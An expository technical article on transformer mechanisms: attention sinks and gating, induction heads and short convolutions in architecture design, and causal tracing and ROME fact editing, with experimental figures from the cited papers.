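Attending to the first token reduces what the head writes only if that token's value vector is small. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that it is much smaller than other tokens' in Llama 3 8B. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the special token that marks the start of the text. The apostrophe has the largest value vector and the start token the smallest, so the head makes a big change after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise. The first position suits this role because the causal mask lets every later token attend to it.

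If this account is right, sinks should disappear when the weights no longer have to sum to one. Gu and colleagues tested this by training models of about 60 million parameters on 5 billion tokens. They counted a head as having a sink if its average weight on the first token exceeded 0.3. With softmax, sinks emerged after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, and 18 per cent of heads had one by the end of training. Models that applied a sigmoid to each score instead had sinks in 0.4 per cent of heads without normalisation and 30 per cent with it. This is strong evidence for the account, because the two sigmoid models differed only in whether the weights had to sum to one.

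The same experiment gives little reason to think that sinks harm a model. In the small models, the loss was 3.73 nats with softmax and 3.70 with the unnormalised sigmoid. At 1 billion parameters, the sigmoid again removed nearly all the sinks, but its loss was slightly higher, at 3.10 compared with 3.07 for softmax.

### Massive activations

Sinks usually occur together with a few very large activations in the residual stream. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) define a *massive activation* as one whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama-2-7B, they found at most four among about 40,000 activations in an example. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. These massive activations always occur in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

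An early feed-forward layer writes the huge values into the stream at the first token. Before each later attention step, the model rescales the vector to a standard size, which shrinks everything except the two huge entries to almost nothing, so the result is nearly the same whatever the token was. The head's matrices then turn the rescaled vector into a nearly constant key, which most queries match, and a nearly constant value. This would explain why line breaks worked almost as well as the original tokens in StreamingLLM. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced the massive activations to a single input channel of that feed-forward layer, which triggers them when its value passes a threshold.

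Sun and colleagues also set the four activations in Llama-2-7B to zero, which raised perplexity to infinity and cut average accuracy on five tests from 69 to 37 per cent. Setting them to their average values instead changed almost nothing. The model therefore depends on these activations, but as constants that carry no information about the text.

Massive activations make it harder to use quantisation to lower the cost of running a model. Quantisation stores activations in fewer bits, for example as 8-bit integers, which allow 256 levels. If the levels have to cover the range from −2,600 to 2,600, they are about 20 apart, and an ordinary activation of 0.2 rounds to zero. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that some activations in Gemma 3 exceeded 65,536, roughly the largest number that the common 16-bit format can hold, and caused numerical failures.

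### Learned sink scores in gpt-oss

If a head needs a place for unused weight, a designer can provide one that is not a token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a pair of open-weight models in which each head has a learned number $b$ in the denominator of its softmax:

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}})}{e^{b} + \sum_{s' \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_{s'}/\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}})}.$$

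With $b = 4$ and three tokens scoring 0, the tokens again get 5 per cent in total. The remaining 95 per cent multiplies no value vector; as *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, the model discards it without scaling the other weights back up. Although $b$ is the same for every text, the token scores vary, so the head can still write a lot when a token is a good match. Setting $b = 0$ gives the "off-by-one" softmax that Evan Miller proposed in a 2023 blog post.

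Earlier experiments had given mixed support for the idea. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model with the off-by-one softmax, and it still relied on the first few tokens. Gu and colleagues had more success when they gave each head a learned key whose value was fixed at zero. The sinks moved from the first token to this key in 73 per cent of heads, and no head kept a sink on the first token. The change did not noticeably improve the model, whose loss was 3.72 nats instead of 3.73.

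OpenAI cites Miller and Xiao and colleagues, but its description of the architecture includes no comparison with a model that lacks the learned scores. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that gpt-oss-20b still had sinks despite the learned scores, and that their strength rose and fell from layer to layer. The paper suggests that the model still uses massive activations at the first token because a learned score without a value vector cannot add a constant to the stream. That explanation fits poorly with the result of Gu and colleagues, whose learned key had no value either. The results may differ because a learned key's score depends on the query, whereas $b$ is a fixed number, or because the models Gu and colleagues used were far smaller.

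### A gate after attention

A different approach leaves softmax alone and scales down what the head writes. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, use the formula

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta),$$

where $Y$ is the output of the attention heads before the output matrix, $X$ is the rescaled residual stream at the receiving position, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which gives numbers between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A gate value of 0.05 reduces that entry to a twentieth. A head can then spread its weights over irrelevant tokens and still write almost nothing.

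Qiu and colleagues, most of them on Alibaba's Qwen team, compared more than 30 variants. They tried gates on the queries, the keys, the values, the heads' outputs, and the result of the output matrix. They also varied whether a gate acted on whole heads or single entries, whether heads shared it, whether it multiplied or added, and which activation function it used. Most of these tests used a mixture-of-experts model trained on 400 billion tokens, with 15 billion parameters, 2.54 billion of them active for each token.

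| Variant | Perplexity | Average weight on first token |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| Gate on each entry of the heads' outputs | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| One gate value per head | 5.792 | 7.3% |
| Gate on outputs, shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% |
| Gate on the values | 5.820 | 29.7% |
| Gate on outputs that cannot go below 0.5 | 5.900 | 45.1% |
| Gate on outputs that ignores the input | 5.917 | 36.4% |

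The best gate lowered the loss by 0.045 nats and added 201 million parameters. Using the same number of parameters for extra query heads lowered the loss by only 0.012 nats. One gate value per head lowered it by 0.040 nats with only 1.6 million extra parameters. Gates on the queries or keys, or after the output matrix, had little effect.

The gains varied more in dense models of 1.7 billion parameters, where the researchers narrowed the feed-forward layers to keep the parameter counts equal. In the longest run, on 3.5 trillion tokens, perplexity fell from 6.180 to 6.130, a gain of only 0.008 nats. In a deeper model trained on 1 trillion tokens, the gain was 0.036 nats. The gate also made training more stable. At a learning rate of 0.008, the deeper model failed to train without a gate, while the gated version did better than it had at the lower rate.

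Gating also helped when the researchers extended the models to texts longer than those used in training. On RULER, a test of long-context ability, the gated model scored 59 at 128,000 tokens and the ungated one 32. Before the extension, the two models scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens, the longest length used in training, with 79.8 for the gated model and 79.5 for the ungated one. Qiu and colleagues infer that sinks may do no harm within the training length, which agrees with the small effects that Gu and colleagues measured.

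Alibaba has put the gate into its products. The conference version of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* says that the Qwen3-Next models use it, and Raschka, in *Gated Attention*, also lists Qwen3-Coder-Next and Qwen3.5. Raschka describes the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Next as having 48 layers, with gated softmax attention in only every fourth one. The rest use Gated DeltaNet instead, which takes less compute. Adoption shows that the Qwen team trusts the gate, but these models differ from earlier ones in too many other ways to measure what the gate adds.

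### Where the gain comes from

The paper's results suggest that removing attention sinks accounts for only part of the lower loss. The gate that cannot go below 0.5 left the sinks almost unchanged but still achieved 47 per cent of the best gate's reduction in loss, measured in nats. The gate shared by all heads achieved 85 per cent, although the first token still received 30 per cent of the attention weight. A variant with no gate, which only rescaled each head's output to a standard size, achieved two thirds of the reduction.

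Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations for the gain, non-linearity and sparsity, rather than the removal of sinks as such. A head multiplies each token's vector by the value matrix and later by the output matrix, with only a weighted average in between, so the two matrices act as a single linear map of low rank. A gate or a rescaling between them lets the head compute things that no such map can, which explains why a gate placed after the output matrix barely helped. As for sparsity, the best gate's values averaged 0.12, and performance was worse when the values could not fall close to zero or did not depend on the token receiving the information. Sparsity also removed the sinks, so the sink account may well explain part of the gain that non-linearity does not.

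The gate experiments also show that a model can have attention sinks without massive activations. Gating the values cut the average size of the largest activations from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received 30 per cent of the attention weight.

### Which came first, the account or the gate

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) designed an attention gate based on an account of idle heads, before attention sinks had been named. *Quantizable Transformers* investigated why transformers are hard to quantise. In BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, they traced the outliers to heads that put nearly all their weight on punctuation and separator tokens with small values, and so left the residual stream almost unchanged. Softmax can give a token a weight of exactly zero only if the gap between scores is infinite, so training keeps pushing the scores apart and the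 outliers keep growing. They therefore proposed a sigmoid gate on each head's output, much like the per-head version that Qiu and colleagues later tested.

Bondarenko and colleagues' gate had the predicted effect. After 8-bit quantisation, BERT's perplexity was 4.65 with the gate and 1,294 without it. Before quantisation, it was 4.45 with the gate and 4.49 without it, and in the largest model they tried (1.3 billion parameters) the gate made perplexity slightly worse. They were careful not to claim a general improvement.

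Qiu and colleagues arrived at the gate differently, starting from Switch Heads, a design in which a sigmoid router selects among several expert versions of a head's matrices. When they cut the number of experts to one, leaving nothing to select, the gain remained, so it had to come from the sigmoid itself. They then compared gates in many positions and found that the best one had values mostly near zero. Only then did they hypothesise that it would reduce sinks, and measure them. They cite Bondarenko and colleagues as the closest earlier work, so they knew the older argument, but their paper does not give it as the reason for trying a gate.

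The explanation of attention sinks led to a gate, but the evidence that persuaded a major developer to adopt one came from a broad comparison, and the explanation was added afterwards. The learned scores in gpt-oss are much more directly connected to the research on sinks, but the published evidence that they improve the model is much weaker.

### Artefact or useful work

Barbero and colleagues object to treating sinks as a defect. Over many layers, attention can mix the vectors at different positions until they are too similar for the model to tell the tokens apart. A head that attends to a sink mixes very little, so sinks would protect against this. If so, models trained on longer texts should have more sinks. To check, they trained models of about 120 million parameters and found almost no sinks at a context length of 128 tokens and many at longer ones.

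Their other evidence is less decisive. In Llama 3.1, 46 per cent of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model gave the first token an average weight above 0.8, compared with 78 per cent in the 405-billion-parameter model. That fits the theory, but the larger model also has 16 times as many heads, and more of them may be irrelevant to any given text. Removing the start token from a model trained with it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 nats. This shows that the finished model relied on the token, but the sigmoid models of Gu and colleagues learned to do without sinks and performed almost as well.

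These results are compatible if models benefit from heads that often write very little, and sinks are how an ordinary softmax transformer achieves this. A measurement by Qiu and colleagues supports this reading. In their gated model, the heads' outputs had an average size of 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after it. The ungated model, which had sinks, also averaged close to 0.05. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues theoretically that sinks are necessary for tasks in which a model should act only when a trigger appears, but the claim is limited to softmax. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) considers another way to switch attention off, in which each token attends to itself.

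Other work from 2026 suggests that sinks are not all alike. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identified the components that produce sinks in that model. Each component is absent from some other models that still have sinks, so different circuits can produce the same pattern. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that generate text by filling in masked tokens over several rounds. In these models, sinks move between rounds, and masking the strongest ones does little damage.

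*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reports that sinks can do different jobs even when they look the same on an attention map. Some suppress a head's output, while others serve as a shared place through which tokens communicate. A gate directly replaces the first kind, but a model that loses the second kind has to pass the shared information some other way. Designers cannot tell which kind a model has from the weight on the first token alone.

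## Induction heads and short convolutions

A short convolution needs a stronger justification than an attention gate, which makes sense if heads often have little to write. The convolution makes sense if models repeatedly need one specific operation, passing information from each token to the next. The best-studied mechanism that needs this operation is the *induction circuit*, which lets a model continue a sequence that has already appeared in the text.

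### The circuit step by step

Suppose a text mentions "Tim Rice" and, some sentences later, "Tim" again, with each word a single token. The circuit predicts "Rice" in two steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at "Rice" attends to "Tim" and writes into the residual stream at "Rice" that the preceding token was "Tim".
2. In a later layer, an *induction head* at the second "Tim" forms a query that matches any position preceded by "Tim". The key at "Rice" matches, because it now includes what the earlier head wrote. The induction head copies the value from that position and makes "Rice" more likely as the next token.

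The same steps work for any sequence "A B … A", including names the model never met in training.

A standard transformer needs two attention layers for this because a head's score for a source position depends only on the query at the receiving position and the key at the source. In the first layer, the key at "Rice" contains nothing about "Tim". Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer attention-only models never develop induction heads. These models learn which token tends to follow another, plus fixed patterns in which an earlier token A makes C more likely after B.

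A one-layer transformer can do the task, but very inefficiently. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models* (Part 4.1), trained small transformers to copy sequences of 500 tokens. Two-layer models succeeded with vectors of 16 entries, while one-layer models needed at least 128, presumably because they had to gather most of the text at one position and use the feed-forward layer to find the match.

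The circuit can also take a while to form during training. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, showed for a minimal task and a modified transformer that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. Building in the circuit's first step might therefore help even if the model would eventually learn it, although the previous-token heads in Trott's Pythia models appeared so early that building them in would have saved little time.

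### Changing the keys to test the account

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads account for most *in-context learning*, which they defined as a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured it as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. In models with at least two layers, this difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the same period in which induction heads formed.

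That is only a correlation, and something else in the same window could have caused both changes. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that induction would need only one layer. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes every key with the one before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\alpha$ is one learned number per head and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Suppose $\sigma(\alpha)$ is 0.3, and the query at the second "Tim" scores 10 against the ordinary key of "Tim" and 0 against every other key. The mixed key at "Rice" then scores 7, and the mixed keys at the two occurrences of "Tim" score 3 each. With ten other tokens at 0, softmax gives "Rice" about 96 per cent of the weight. The head has done the whole job without any help from an earlier layer.

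If induction heads drive in-context learning, smeared keys should let one-layer models acquire it and might let deeper models acquire it sooner. Both happened, which is much better evidence than the original correlation because the hypothesis predicted the result of a specific intervention. Olsson and colleagues used the architectural change to test whether induction heads cause in-context learning. They did not propose smeared keys as a way to build better models.

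They also ablated heads, and removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) adds a more specific test in a small model trained to pick the correct label from two. Removing the first-layer heads' direct effect on the output, while preserving what they had passed to the second layer, left accuracy at 99.98 per cent. The second-layer heads were therefore producing the answer, as the two-step account implies.

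The evidence for large models was weaker from the start. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models and described that evidence as mostly correlational. They also warned that the mechanism behind in-context learning could change later in training.

### Associative recall as a design test

A *short causal convolution* replaces each vector with a weighted sum of itself and the few vectors before it. The weights are learned and are the same at every position. Smeared keys are the simplest example, a convolution over two keys.

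*Hungry Hungry Hippos*, the 2022 paper that introduced the H3 architecture, put the same step into a model without ordinary attention. H3 uses state space models, which carry a fixed-size state from token to token instead of looking back at every earlier token. One component shifts the keys by one position, so the key at "Rice" is the one computed from "Tim". A second stores information only when the shifted key is active, and the query at the later "Tim" reads it out. The paper proves that this arrangement can solve *associative recall*, the task of returning the value paired with a given key earlier in the sequence.

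*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) makes the link from interpretability to design explicit. It reports that designers adopted associative recall as a test because earlier work, including that of Olsson and colleagues, had tied it to in-context learning. Arora and colleagues asked why H3 and similar architectures, which passed this test perfectly, still predicted real text less well than transformers.

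The 2023 paper *Zoology* compared 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and isolated the tokens that seemed to require recall. A token counted if it completed a pair of tokens that had appeared earlier in the same text but no more than 1,250 times in the training data. These tokens made up 6.4 per cent of the total but accounted for 82 per cent of the average gap in loss between attention and its competitors. On them, a 70-million-parameter transformer beat a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Hyena, an architecture that uses convolutions as long as the text.

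The old test missed the problem because it was too easy. It had one question per sequence, always at the same position, and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Arora and colleagues' version has several questions at varying positions and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. With two layers and sequences of 64 to 512 tokens, attention solved it perfectly using vectors of 64 entries. The convolutional models scored above 90 per cent only when their vectors had at least as many entries as the sequence had tokens. A test derived from an interpretability finding can leave out the part of the ability that matters in practice.

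To test whether recall was what these models lacked, Arora and colleagues built BaseConv, a simple convolutional model, and gave it three attention layers that acted only on selected tokens. The table shows the losses in nats for models of about 360 million parameters.

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| BaseConv without attention | 2.40 | 1.79 |
| Attention at random tokens | 2.56 | 1.82 |
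| Attention at tokens that occurred before | 2.26 | 0.86 |
| Attention at tokens chosen by a learned rule | 2.26 | 0.96 |
| Attention at all tokens | 2.15 | 0.67 |

Attention at repeated tokens closed about 85 per cent of the recall gap. Comparison with the random control slightly overstates the benefit, because at this size random selection left the model worse overall than no attention. At about 160 million parameters, random selection closed roughly a third of the gap and targeted selection closed 84 per cent, so the effect is still large.

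These results concern the second step of the induction circuit more than the first. A convolution with fixed weights always reads tokens at the same distances, which works well for fetching the previous token but poorly for finding an earlier "Tim" that might be 10 or 400 tokens back. Finding it requires an operation that depends on the text, which a short convolution doesn't provide.

Designers kept using small recall tasks after this. Based, a 2024 architecture with recall as an explicit goal, combines a low-compute form of attention over the whole text with ordinary attention over a short window. That same year, Poli and colleagues assembled a wider set of synthetic tasks to screen candidate designs before expensive training runs.

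### Canon layers

Allen-Zhu also started from associative recall. Using attention over the entire text to fetch something from the neighbouring token is, in his phrase, shooting a bird with a cannon. His *Canon layers* do it with a convolution over four tokens:

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i \odot h_{t-i},$$

where each $w_i$ is a learned vector. A designer can insert them before attention, on the queries, keys and values, before the feed-forward layer or inside it. In the copying test, one attention layer with a Canon layer did as well as two attention layers, again with vectors of only 16 entries.

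The more interesting results came from harder synthetic tasks. In one, the model gets a shuffled list of links between items and must name the item $k$ links after a given one, with no intermediate steps written out. Ordinary transformers of up to 12 layers, trained on questions with up to eight links, scored close to zero on four-link questions. With Canon layers at all four places, they scored above 50 per cent on eight-link questions.

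Associative recall can't explain a gain of this size. As Allen-Zhu points out, a Canon layer saves at most one attention layer on recall, and one extra layer does not double the number of links a model can follow. Putting Canon layers only in the first block recovered a small part of the improvement. In some runs, models with and without Canon layers learned one-link questions equally fast and differed only on questions with two or more links.

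In his own explanation, a model learns one-link questions first, then two-link questions, and so on. Each new stage requires earlier positions to keep details that were useless for the previous stage, and a convolution gives the training signal a short, direct path back to those positions. The learning curves fit this account, but they don't isolate the proposed mechanism. Convolutions with fixed random weights also gave large gains, which suggests that having some path between neighbouring positions matters more than exactly what information it carries.

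The benefit was hard to see at first in real text because, with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the differences were generally smaller than the variation between random seeds. Allen-Zhu's sequel, Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025), compared larger models trained on the same data in the same order, at two learning rates each. The table gives scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and how many fewer training tokens, as a percentage, the Canon model needed to reach the ordinary model's final score.

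| Parameters and training tokens | Ordinary | With Canon | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 44.5 | 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 45.5 | 46.8 | 37% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 53.2 | 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 60.6 | 62.4 | 28% |

In all four settings, the worst Canon run had a higher average score across 13 benchmarks than the best ordinary run. The Canon layers added at most 0.15 per cent to the parameters. In a simple implementation, they slowed training steps by about 13 per cent, so a 30 per cent saving in tokens reduces training time by roughly 20 per cent. Allen-Zhu timed a newer implementation on a different model and found a slowdown of 2 to 3 per cent.

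This is good evidence of benefit, but the Canon models also used less *rotary position encoding*, a method that makes attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. Allen-Zhu did not test the two changes separately at this scale, which matters most for the recall results. When he scattered statements of five people's birth years among about 4,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked for the first person's, accuracy at 1.3 billion parameters rose from 39.8 to 93.1 per cent. But such prompts can slightly exceed the length used in training, and reducing the position encoding is known to help there.

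The most dramatic prediction from the synthetic task also remains unconfirmed, because almost no model trained on real text could answer questions that required following two links. Even the transformers with 8 billion parameters answered only about 50 per cent correctly, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

### Convolutions adopted for other reasons

Research on induction heads had little or no influence on many designs that use short convolutions. Primer, which applies them to queries, keys and values, was found by an automated architecture search in 2021, before Elhage and colleagues described induction heads. Conformer combined convolution with attention to extract features from speech. RWKV, a recurrent language model, mixes each token with the one before it. Gated linear attention is a relative of attention that requires less compute. Its developers added a convolution to their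 code after publishing the original design, and Allen-Zhu reports that the model performs poorly without it.

Current hybrid models mostly get their convolutions as part of a layer someone else designed. The Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3-Next and the Mamba2 layers in Falcon-H1 both include a short convolution that goes back to H3. These convolutions can therefore be traced to work on associative recall, but a developer can choose Gated DeltaNet for its speed on long texts without having any view about induction.

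Two large open mixture-of-experts models have added convolutions around attention more deliberately. Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, applies them to keys and values, while Marin 535B-A23B applies them only to keys, as Olsson and colleagues did with their smearing. Both models also apply convolutions to the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers. The induction account explains the convolutions on keys quite well, but it doesn't explain the others, which give the model general access to short sequences of tokens and so partly duplicate Engram's lookup memory.

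### Which heads few-shot learning needs

Induction heads seemed so important for design because of the claim that they drive in-context learning in large models. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this claim in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They studied few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains several examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, followed by a new case.

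They compared induction heads with *function vector heads*, whose output encodes the task. To find these, they averaged each head's output over correct prompts for a task and inserted the average into a prompt with shuffled answers. If the right answer became more likely, the head carried information about the task. The two groups hardly overlapped, and in seven of the 12 models no head ranked in the top 2 per cent for both. But heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other, which could have misled earlier ablation studies.

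Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while keeping the strongest function vector heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, this reduced few-shot accuracy only about as much as removing random heads did. Removing function vector heads while keeping the strongest induction heads reduced accuracy severely. The two groups mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

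This contradicts Olsson and colleagues less than it seems, because the two teams measured different things. When Yin and Steinhardt switched to measuring the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank with size. Induction heads do help a model use repeated text, but the further assumption that they also let it pick up a new task from examples looks wrong for larger models.

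Induction may still matter during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had started out as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function vector mechanism. If they are right, ablating induction heads in a finished model understates their contribution, and making them easier to form could help a model even though it later relies on other heads. Testing this would require preventing induction heads from forming and checking whether function vector heads still develop, which their study did not do.

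The case for short convolutions no longer depends on the answer. A model needs information from neighbouring tokens for many purposes, and a convolution can supply it with little compute. Allen-Zhu's comparison of recurrent designs supports this reason. Gated DeltaNet has a more elaborate rule for updating memory than gated linear attention, and without Canon layers it scored higher at every size. With Canon layers added to both, their average benchmark scores came within 0.3 points of each other, though Gated DeltaNet kept a one-point lead on MMLU at 8 billion parameters. This suggests that much of the rule's benefit came from local mixing.

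Neither design learned to do the long-range part of recall reliably. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text around the birth years, the best recurrent model with 8 billion parameters answered 68 per cent of the questions correctly, while both transformers answered more than 97 per cent.

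## Locating facts in a model and editing them

In Allen-Zhu's recall test, the birth years were in the prompt and the model only had to find them there. When a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", the answer has to come from its weights. Researchers have directly tested the assumption that, to correct a fact, one should find the weights that hold it and change those, and they found that it is wrong in its simple form.

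### Feed-forward layers as memories

The usual suspects are the feed-forward layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write such a layer, without its bias terms, as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\,v_i,$$

where $k_i$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ its outgoing weights. These keys and values are fixed weights, unlike the ones in attention. If an input matches $k_i$ with strength 0.2, the layer adds $0.2\,v_i$ to the residual stream.

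To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons at random from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. Graduate students read the 25 text fragments that activated each neuron most. They found at least one recognisable pattern for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65 to 80 per cent of the fragments. In the lower layers, the fragments often shared only their last word, while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

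The evidence about the values is weaker. In the upper layers, a value vector's highest-scoring token matched the token that followed the text fragment that most activated the neuron up to 3.5 per cent of the time. That is far above chance (0.0004 per cent) but still rare. A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from every individual neuron's top prediction. So the layer may well work as a memory, but there is little reason to expect it to store each fact in a single neuron.

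### Causal tracing on one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where a model recalls a fact. The method runs the model three times. The probabilities in the first two steps below come from an example in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023).

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers save all its activations.
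2. They add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one saved activation, such as the feed-forward output at the last token of "Needle" in a middle layer. If the probability rises to, say, 0.40, that activation has an indirect effect of 0.399, or 43 per cent of what the noise removed.

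In practice, researchers often restore several adjacent layers at once because a single layer's contribution is small, which also blurs the location.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Around that position, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. They concluded that middle feed-forward layers retrieve stored information about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could store any fact equally well.

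### The ROME edit

They tested this account by changing a fact in a single layer, with a method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats the second matrix $W$ of a feed-forward layer as a memory that returns the value $Wk$ for a key $k$. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a key $k_*$ for the subject and a value $v_*$ for the new fact. The key is the average neuron activity at the subject's last token over a set of short texts. For the value, gradient descent searches for an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing much else about how it describes the Space Needle. The edit is then

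$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*},$$

where $C$ is estimated from the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. Other keys change in proportion to their overlap with $k_*$. If $C$ were the identity matrix, a key at right angles to $k_*$ would keep its old value, while a key of the same length with a cosine of 0.5 would receive half the change. The matrix $C$ adjusts the update to disturb common keys as little as possible.

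Meng and colleagues compared editing methods on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-2 XL assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the true one, for the edited prompt and for paraphrases. It also gives the percentage in which the true answer was still more probable for similar subjects that should not have changed.

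| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" reports that ROME was the only method tested that did well on all three measures. When the layer was varied, edits generalised best in the middle of the network, peaking at layer 18, close to where tracing effects were strong. The paper presents this as confirmation that it had found where the model stored facts. But the comparison used averages over many facts, and average tracing effects and average editing success could peak at similar layers even if tracing a particular fact didn't help in editing it.

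### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

If tracing shows where to edit, a fact with a large tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to change at layer 6 than a fact traced to layer 18. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, already answered correctly. They traced each fact and used ROME to edit it separately at nine layers. Their main measure, the rewrite score, is the rise in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

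The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, and close to zero in most other layers. Hase and colleagues also used regression to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent, and the two together 94.8 per cent.

The 94.7 per cent figure overstates how much the choice of layer matters. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from that layer, leaving little for tracing to explain. Paraphrases are a harder test. For these, the choice of layer explained 27.9 per cent of the variance and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3 per cent, so tracing is still nearly useless as a guide to which layer to edit. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL,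 for a second dataset, and for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

One could object that inserting a false fact is the wrong task, and that location should matter more for erasing or strengthening a fact the model already has. Hase and colleagues tried four other tasks. One of them, fact forcing, copies the set-up of causal tracing by making the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject. The table shows how much of the variance in rewrite score they could explain when fine-tuning five adjacent layers.

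| Task | Layer only | Layer and tracing effect |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Restore the answer given under noise | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| Erase the true answer | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Strengthen the true answer | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Fact forcing | 63.4% | 66.6% |

Tracing helped most in fact forcing, a task with no practical use. The largest gain for any combination of task and editing method was 3.2 percentage points.

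### Carrying, storing and being changeable

ROME works and tracing finds real effects, but tracing a fact doesn't show where to edit it. These findings can all be true because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Suppose layer 5 stores the fact and writes "Seattle" into the stream at "Needle". Restoring the stream at layer 10 brings the answer back, even though layer 10 only carries what layer 5 wrote. An edit at layer 8 can add a vector that cancels "Seattle" and supplies "Paris", and later layers will read the new sum. Tracing feed-forward outputs instead of the whole stream comes closer to finding where a fact is stored, but those outputs also depend on what earlier layers wrote.

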